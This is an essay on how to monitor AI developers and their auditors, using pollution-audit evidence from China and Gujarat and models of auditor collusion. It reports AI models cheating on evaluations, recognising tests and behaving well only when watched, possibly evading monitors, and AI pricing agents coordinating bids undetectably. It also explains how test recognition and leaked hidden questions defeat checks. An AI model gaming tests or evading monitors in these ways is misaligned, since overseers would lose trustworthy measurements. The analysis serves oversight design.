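An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. None of these figures measures how often the model would have succeeded if it had made all ten attempts honestly. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

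Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. A developer could claim exemption based on the 11.3-hour estimate, but that estimate's interval extends to 40 hours, and the other two estimates are above the limit. The right verdict is "undecidable". METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement is reasonable, though OpenAI supplied the other scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication.

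All three estimates also depend on METR having detected all the cheating. Any cheating it missed would count as an ordinary success and inflate even the lowest estimate.

Developers also have a reason to improve the rate of detected cheating, which limits its use as a safety metric. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The drop in flags between Sol and GPT-6 Astra could likewise reflect either less misbehaviour or better evasion.

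### Test where the model can't recognise a test

METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better during the test than at other times, even if nobody trained it to.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 70% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly on those. It then misbehaves on only 3% of the test tasks. A monitor who knew the recognition rate could recover the true figure by dividing 3% by the unrecognised share, 0.3. But if the model had recognised 90% of the test tasks, the same 3% would mean that it misbehaved on 30% of ordinary tasks. With more test tasks, the monitor could measure the 3% more precisely but still couldn't tell which case applied.

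Volkswagen deliberately built this kind of recognition into its cars. In September 2015, American regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate for laboratory conditions, and repeating the test would have produced the same result. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

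The equivalent for an AI agent is to measure it during ordinary work, or to build test tasks from real ones so that the agent can't tell the two apart. A monitor could also compare the agent's behaviour on tasks where its reasoning mentions a test with its behaviour on other tasks. These mentions give only a lower limit on how often the agent recognises a test, since it may recognise one without writing so.

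### Compare reported pollution with satellite readings

Volkswagen gamed a test that others ran. Chinese power plants and cities reported their own pollution, and researchers later compared those reports with satellite measurements that the plants and cities could not alter.

In July 2014, China lowered the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal-fired power plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". Sensors in the plants' chimneys recorded the gas every hour, and the plants uploaded the readings to public websites. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared these readings with satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres of each plant.

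The paper measures the changes in log points, a scale on which a fall of 51 points is a fall of about 40%.

| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 | −51 points (−40%) | +0.4 points (no clear change) |
| Other regions | 200 | −33 points (−28%) | −21 points (−19%) |

The satellites also detect pollution from other sources, so the two columns need not match exactly. But if plants in the key regions had really cut their emissions by 40%, the satellites should have detected at least part of the drop.

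The discrepancy is suggestive but not conclusive. In the other regions, the satellite readings fell 0.64 times as much as the chimney readings. At that ratio, they should have fallen by about 33 points in the key regions. The standard errors there are about 24 points for the chimney readings and 10 for the satellite readings. If the errors are independent and the ratio is right, the shortfall is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly under the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require.

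Instead of falsifying readings, some plants may have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no sensors, in which case every reading could be true. *Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants* estimates that 3–4% of thermal power capacity lay outside the sensor network between 2014 and 2017, so the shift may have been possible only at certain plants. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that emissions from neighbouring factories had risen. They did find that plants in the key regions, but not elsewhere, reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average.

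Many plants nevertheless reported violations. After the deadline, the share of hours in which key-region plants reported meeting the limit fell from 100% to around 50%. Karplus and colleagues concluded that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased where compliance was harder. China had also historically punished false data less severely than excess pollution so, in the model's terms, the penalty for cheating stayed low as the reward for reporting a good number rose.

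### Send readings directly to the monitor

Chinese cities offer a cleaner comparison, because the government changed who handled the readings without changing the instruments. Local officials used to collect data on airborne particles (PM10) and pass it to the central authorities, which didn't validate it. Starting around 2012, cities switched to a system that sent the data automatically in real time.

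In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared reports from just before and just after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level after automation, and stayed higher. Satellite readings showed no such jump. Greenstone and colleagues point out that the PM10 instruments and measuring method did not change, so new equipment can't explain the difference.

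The increase varied widely between cities. It was statistically significant in 33 cities, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. A regulator who corrected every city's old figures by the same 35% would have penalised cities that had reported honestly.

Officials could have lowered the figures by entering false numbers or by leaving out the most polluted hours. The jump doesn't show how much each method contributed. The new system also required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average, up from 12, which made it harder to leave out polluted hours.

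An AI developer could likewise have its testing software send every result to the monitor as soon as it exists, including results from failed and abandoned runs. This would prevent the developer from choosing which results to report, but it wouldn't stop someone from interfering with what is being measured. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of pollution monitors, which would lower the reading even if the system transmitted it without altering it. A model that detects that it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends would distort an automatic score in much the same way.

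### Compare the parties with one another

Two parties can together harm someone else even when each one's record looks normal. For example, suppose two firms bid in a series of auctions, and the seller receives the higher bid each time. Each firm bids 1 half the time and 3 half the time. If the bids are independent, both are 1 in a quarter of the auctions, so the seller receives 2.5 on average. If the firms always make the same bid, the seller receives only 2 on average. Each firm still bids 1 and 3 equally often, so an auditor who reads only one firm's bids can't tell the two cases apart, however many auctions the record covers.

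*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for pricing by AI agents. If coordination leaves each bidder's own pattern of bids unchanged, a test of one bidder's history flags a coordinating bidder no more often than an honest one. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of flagging the coordinating bidder. The proof doesn't cover coordination that carries over from one auction to the next, which can leave a pattern in each bidder's own record.

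Even if the firms have not agreed to anything, their agents may react to the market in similar ways because they use the same underlying model. The researchers tested this in a simulated auction with 20 models from 19 developers, each running under three different sets of instructions. After controlling for the features of each order, they found that bids from two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models.

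The correlation was small (0.053), varied between developers, and disappeared when the researchers made the models' answers more random. The experiment is good evidence that sharing a model can link competitors' bids, but weaker evidence that the link currently costs sellers much.

To detect such a link, a monitor has to compare the firms' records, and even then the result can be hard to interpret. In 24 days of data from a real cryptocurrency auction, many pairs of bidders were strongly correlated for lawful reasons, often because one operator ran several accounts. More data didn't help, because the lawful correlation stayed just as high. Those bidders weren't language models, so the auction shows only how difficult detection would be.

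Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market contains instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. In one day's auction data, grouping 40 bidding accounts under their 23 operators raised a standard measure of market concentration by 247.5%. A regulator of AI pricing agents could begin by requiring each firm to declare which model and version it uses. This would take little effort, but someone would need to check the declarations.

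### Checks and what they cost

Hidden tests are harder to game, but a test may not stay hidden after its first use. Singh and colleagues note that a developer who serves its own model to Arena can collect every prompt that Arena sends it. A developer can collect a monitor's questions in the same way if the monitor tests the model through the developer's servers. The monitor then has to replace the questions regularly or run the model on a machine that the developer can't observe. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, so someone independent of both the developer and the monitor should review them.

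Replacing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model scores 90 on the published test and 78 on a new hidden one. The 12-point drop might be due to gaming, or the new test might be harder. If scores also drop by 5 points for models whose developers had seen neither test, gaming could account for about 7 of the 12 points. The monitor therefore has to keep suitable comparison models available and pay to run them each time the questions change.

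Outcome data from outsiders are harder to game because the monitored party doesn't produce them. For an AI agent, they might include customers' records of failed tasks, refund claims or security reports from other companies. These data usually arrive late and cover only some cases. Karplus and colleagues had sensor data for 256 power plants but could use only 35 in the satellite comparison, because the rest were too close to other plants. Customers' records also contain private information, and a rise in complaints may simply reflect a rise in use.

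An easier check is to look for suspiciously many results just below a limit. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) applied it to 113 Chinese cities, whose officials were judged partly on the number of "blue-sky days" with a pollution index below 100. Each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point to a city's environmental assessment, up to a ceiling. Between 2001 and 2010, about half of the cities had a sharp break in the distribution of their reported PM10 levels at the cut-off for a blue-sky day.

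A city can lawfully produce a cluster of readings just below a pollution limit, for example by banning some cars on bad days. But no city controls its air precisely enough to finish just under the limit every time, so real reductions should leave a smooth distribution without a sudden break. Ghanem and Zhang still call the breaks only suggestive, because that reasoning depends on assumptions about how pollution varies.

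If the law required companies to report AI incidents that caused damage above a certain amount, a monitor could run the same check on their damage estimates. Suppose 40 estimates were close to the limit, with 30 just below it and 10 just above. If each estimate were equally likely to fall on either side, 30 or more would fall below the limit only about once in a thousand times. With only eight estimates, six or more would fall below it about once in seven times, which is far too often to justify an accusation.

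The check doesn't suit limits on training compute, because a developer can choose the size of a run quite precisely. A run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the Illinois threshold, may result from ordinary, lawful planning. The monitor would have to verify the operation count, for instance against the capacity of the developer's chips.

The parties can avoid many disputes over metrics by agreeing on the measure beforehand. They should fix the version to be tested, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the treatment of cheating, and require the developer to disclose every attempt. But a fixed measure gives the developer a stable target and may not cover a new form of gaming. METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested Sol, but still didn't trust the number the rule produced.

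The agreement should therefore also specify when a test yields no usable score. It might call the result "undecidable" if the tester detects cheating in more than 5% of attempts at long tasks. Like a lost log, an undecidable result should have consequences for the developer, such as no release until a retest, paid for by the developer, supports the safety claim.

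## Choose, pay and check the monitor

A developer that must pay for a retest will usually want to choose the tester. It may prefer testers with a reputation for leniency, and testers who hope for its next contract have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to. Matching logs or re-running training segments achieves little if the people doing it won't report what they find. Anyone who relies on a verdict should therefore ask who appointed the monitor, who paid for the work and whether anybody checked it.

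### Collusion and capture

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) interviewed people on both sides for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and heard that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200–300. Taking and analysing the required samples would have cost more than that, so some auditors probably never took them. In those cases the auditor and the factory were colluding, because both knew that the passing report wasn't based on the required work.

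Credit ratings provide a likely example of capture. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Secret deals could explain this pattern, but so could analysts who give large clients the benefit of the doubt each time and sincerely believe every rating.

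An investigator might prove collusion by finding a payment or a message. Capture may leave neither.

### The price of a false report

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) analyses collusion with a model of three parties. A principal hires a supervisor to find out how well an agent is working. In an AI audit, the principal might be a regulator, the supervisor an auditor and the agent a developer.

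In Tirole's example, an engineer inspects a sample of the pieces a worker has made and tells the firm how many are faulty. If the firm can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can get an honest report cheaply. It pays the engineer a fixed wage that doesn't depend on the report, so the engineer gains nothing by lying.

That solution fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. An engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by lying, so even a small favour is enough. If the firm has no other evidence of quality, it would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole points out that this result is extreme. If the firm later observes something related to the true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that. He also expects most hidden rewards to be something other than money. For an AI auditor, they might include early access to a new model or the prospect of a job.

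Secret deals are also inefficient because the parties can't enforce them in court and disguising a payment reduces its value. Suppose hiding a violation is worth *G* to the monitored party and a side payment keeps only a share *k* of its value. The monitor can then gain at most *kG*, so it stays honest if honest reporting is worth at least that much. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* doesn't quantify the loss in value. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) credits the version with a fixed cost of collusion to a later paper by Tirole (1992).

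With purely illustrative figures, let *G* be $50 million and *k* be 0.2. The most the monitor can gain from a bribe is $10 million. If it would lose $40 million in future fees when someone caught it lying, and *p* is the chance of that happening, it stays honest if

*p* × $40 million ≥ $10 million, so *p* ≥ 25%

This assumes that an honest report costs the monitor nothing, which is wrong if the monitored party can choose its auditor. Say that $15 million of the $40 million would come from this client, who would go elsewhere after a bad report. An honest monitor then keeps only $25 million. A dishonest one gets $10 million and keeps the full $40 million unless someone catches it. It now stays honest only if

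10 + 40(1 − *p*) ≤ 25, so *p* ≥ 62.5%

Even without a bribe, the required detection rate would be 37.5%. In this example, the client's freedom to change auditors tempts the auditor more than a $10 million bribe does.

The monitor and the monitored party may also agree that the monitor won't check. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The cheapest Gujarat reports may have come from deals of this kind. An auditor who takes no sample has no bad result to hide, so these deals are hard to expose from the auditor's files, and someone has to take the measurement again.

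The model doesn't account for capture because a captured monitor believes its lenient report is true, so it doesn't weigh the value of lying against the value of telling the truth. Raising the penalty for false reports won't deter it, and making secret payments harder won't help if there are none. Duflo and colleagues cite researchers who argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The model can include the fees that make an auditor want to please a client, but not a gradual change in what the auditor considers acceptable.

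### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat's ordinary audit system, factories hired and paid their own auditors, and the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. The rules for auditors nonetheless looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed an inaccurate report. Each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

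Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they selected at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Factories in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
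- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

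Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at comparison factories, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
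| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports compared with back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but only 41% of back-check readings did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. The back-checks found no similar cluster, so factories hadn't simply cleaned up as far as the limit required.

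The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5. Some dishonest reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks did.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system than at comparison factories. Nearly all of the improvement came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the effect depends on a few comparison factories with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

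The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

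The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors report more accurately, because each factory in the reformed group got all four. There is weaker evidence on two of them. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier downward trend. That suggests accuracy pay helped, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks mattered, since auditors at comparison factories reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their clients.

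Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor on higher pay could keep the extra money without doing better work if nobody repeated the measurements. Back-checks would be weak if factories could still seek out lenient auditors. A randomly assigned auditor might still skip the sampling if the fee didn't cover it.

The reforms didn't work merely by attracting better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them than at the factories that had. Any sympathy they felt for their clients didn't stop them from reporting honestly when their incentives changed. This is encouraging for anyone worried about auditors being captured, although these auditors were assigned at random for a year and had little time to grow close to a factory.

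Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry would agree to fund one.

AI audits differ from Gujarat's in two important ways. First, a second team can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but it has no equivalent way to check a judgement about a developer's safety culture. The reforms would suit an AI audit better if its main conclusions rested on things another team could repeat, such as evaluations of a fixed model version. Second, Gujarat had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026)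 reports that dedicated capacity for evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI models was probably only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide in January 2026.

### Four levels of AI audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, while an AAL-4 auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception by a well-funded company.

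| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model through its ordinary interface, selected documents, a few staff | Any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
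| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus attested hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Only AAL-1 was feasible when the paper appeared. AAL-2 was forecast to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies found ways to protect their secrets and evaluators agreed on common methods. That date has passed, but the forecast doesn't show that anyone has completed an AAL-2 audit. A buyer who sees "AAL-2" on a report should look for the evidence the level requires, such as company tests that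 the auditor repeated.

Under the proposal, a developer that pays its own auditor couldn't get above AAL-2, because AAL-3 requires funding from a source other than the audited company. At AAL-2, the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so the audit may be adequate for finding careless work but is a poor basis for ruling out a hidden training run.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the audited company shouldn't pay its auditor. They base this partly on the history of financial auditing, where they say competition for clients led to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, but they don't think that's enough. The auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access to the company's models.

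A common safeguard limits the share of an auditor's fees that can come from any single client, often to 10% or 15%. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need seven of them to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit. An auditor could also take clients elsewhere in the AI industry, but one very large developer might still dominate its income.

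They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well these options work, and they cite few exceptions. They call for urgent research and for progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026.

Finding the money for audits is probably easier than agreeing on who should control it. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for the largest companies.

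### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR doesn't charge companies for investigations like the one into the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they did use its models for free, and estimated that this usage was worth about $400,000. OpenAI also still controlled several things the researchers needed.

OpenAI set the dates the outside reviewers could study, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. They were not to examine earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of more of OpenAI's systems, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They couldn't confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they didn't see before it was published.

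OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone.

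In an unusually open footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and said that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction.

Critics argued against calling the report independent because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access or free computing next time. Others objected that the investigation was too small and too narrow, and that the researchers couldn't query the internal model behind most of the activity. One proposed alternative was an investigator with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. Companies would have a legal duty to cooperate after serious incidents.

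In its defence, METR says the researchers stand by their substantive claims and conclusions despite these trade-offs. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and twice invited them back when they needed more data. The researchers also negotiated a statement at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the text. Without that statement, readers couldn't have told a minor redaction from a serious one.

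The report contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts, so the company didn't use its powers to suppress everything unwelcome. But readers can't see how the judgement calls changed the wording. An auditor under this sort of pressure might describe a failure more gently or put it on a later page without stating anything false, and a redaction statement wouldn't reveal that.

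These terms create the conditions for capture, though I see no evidence of collusion in them. A company's invitation is valuable to an evaluator even without a fee, and in the model, losing future invitations has the same effect as losing the client's $15 million in fees. Giving a regulator the researchers' draft from before OpenAI's comments would partly help, because someone outside both organisations could see what changed. A legal right to enter after a serious incident would help more, because the evaluator would no longer need to stay on good terms with the company to be allowed back.

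### Current laws and pledges

Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers hire their own auditors for the yearly audit. Cooley reports that the auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, and identify any material departures from the law. The auditor must have suitable expertise and avoid specified conflicts of interest. If a company first qualifies as a large developer after the law takes effect in 2028, the requirement starts 90 days after it qualifies.

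Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version.

The main Illinois arrangement resembles Gujarat's before the experiment, with the monitored party choosing its monitor.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the monitor | Who pays | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory | The factory and the regulator get the auditor's report |
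| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, by random draw | A central pool | The same, and engineering colleges repeat some measurements |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | No fee; OpenAI provided computing | The researchers saw the material OpenAI supplied; the public saw the report after OpenAI's redactions |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer, which retains the auditor | The agency and attorney general get the report; the public gets a summary and a redacted version |

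The state will see the auditor's conclusions, but Cooley doesn't describe any duty to repeat part of the audit. Without a repeat check, the agency will struggle to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Developers will also care strongly about the report's wording. Cooley warns that a report could expose weaknesses, giving regulators a roadmap, and serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to their audits before the audits begin.

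Illinois already requires large developers to pay assessments that support the administration of the law. Legislators could build a better system by using similar payments to fund audits and letting the agency appoint the auditors.

In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary but gives a company a presumption that it complies with the AI Act. When they wrote, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

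The newest American commitments are voluntary too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who are present every day could notice problems that a six-day visit would miss, but they would also form closer ties with the staff they were watching, which increases the risk of capture. They will still depend on the companies' goodwill unless the companies give up control over who enters and for how long.

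On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable. The terms of the auditor's appointment matter more than the promise of an audit, because a company that chose, paid and could dismiss its auditor would recreate the incentives that undermined audits in Gujarat.

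### Which remedies would help

Random assignment deals most directly with developers who shop for a lenient auditor. It would be harder for AI than for factories, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems and few organisations have the necessary skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client. A regulator could draw an auditor at random from a short list of qualified ones and keep it in place for two or three years. The regulator would need the legal power to do this, since a developer could otherwise refuse an auditor it disliked. It would also have to protect trade secrets if the same auditor served competing developers.

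With pooled fees, an auditor's next payment would no longer depend on a favourable report. This wouldn't help METR much, because it doesn't charge a fee and depends on access instead. If the developers ran the pool together, they could reward auditors who were lenient towards the whole industry. A regulator or an independent board would be safer, though either might underfund the auditors.

Insurers have a different incentive, because a lenient audit leaves them with a larger bill when they have to pay for an AI accident. Tirole found that collusion needn't cost the principal anything if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and bears the full financial result of the agent's work, and such an insurer comes fairly close to meeting those conditions. But the incentive applies only to harms the policy covers, and only up to the policy's limit. Insurers have been asking governments to settle whether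 they may exclude AI risks altogether.

Rotating auditors makes secret deals harder to sustain, because a developer's promise of future favours is less credible when the two don't expect to work together for years. Tirole gives this as a reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotation also gives an auditor less time to adopt the developer's view of what is normal. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and false reports were common anyway. Each new auditor still wanted the factory's business, so rotation mainly changes which auditor is tempted unless someone outside the factory makes the appointment. It also loses knowledge that an AI auditor may have spent a year acquiring.

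Auditors who compete for a developer's contract have a reason to be lenient. If a regulator instead appoints two auditors who report separately, the developer has to corrupt both. In the earlier example, the two auditors would have to split the $10 million, so each would gain only $5 million from a false report. With $40 million at stake, a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to keep each one honest, and an honest report from either would make the other more likely to be caught. Brundage and colleagues require several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies at AAL-4. Two teams that use the same AI system to read the evidence could miss the same violation without colluding.

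Whistleblower rewards work in a similar way, because a developer that wants to hide a violation must keep everyone who knows about it from talking. Suppose routine checks catch 15% of false reports and an insider independently exposes 12%. Together they catch 1 − 0.85 × 0.88, or about 25%, just enough in the original example. Illinois protects whistleblowers, but protection only limits what they lose by reporting. A reward can also compete with hush money from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for revealing undeclared computing power or theft at AAL-4. A regulator would need to pay only for evidence it could verify, or it would attract false accusations. Rewards also do little to counter capture if insiders share the auditor's relaxed view of the problem.

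A body that oversees auditors could make the penalties credible. The United States created one for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The power to revoke accreditation would put the auditor's future fees at risk, as the model requires. But Gujarat's regulator could already decertify dishonest auditors, and the threat had little effect when almost nobody repeated the auditors' measurements.

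The new body should therefore spend much of its budget on repeating audit work rather than reading the auditors' paperwork. If an auditor filed one false reading, Gujarat's 20% back-check rate would fall slightly short of the 25% needed in the illustrative example. If the auditor filed two, back-checkers would have a 36% chance of repeating at least one of them, assuming independent selection. AI audits are so much rarer than pollution readings that the body could probably repeat part of every audit.

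These repeat checks are also the best available remedy for capture, because they work whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The second team should work from the same model version and records without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the first auditor consistently finds fewer problems, the regulator can act without proving a secret deal. The people who do the checking also need to be independent. In Gujarat, the colleges were not allowed to audit the factories where they checked other auditors' readings, so they could not win contracts there. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years. An AI oversight body could guard against that by occasionally having a foreign regulator's staff repeat its own checks.
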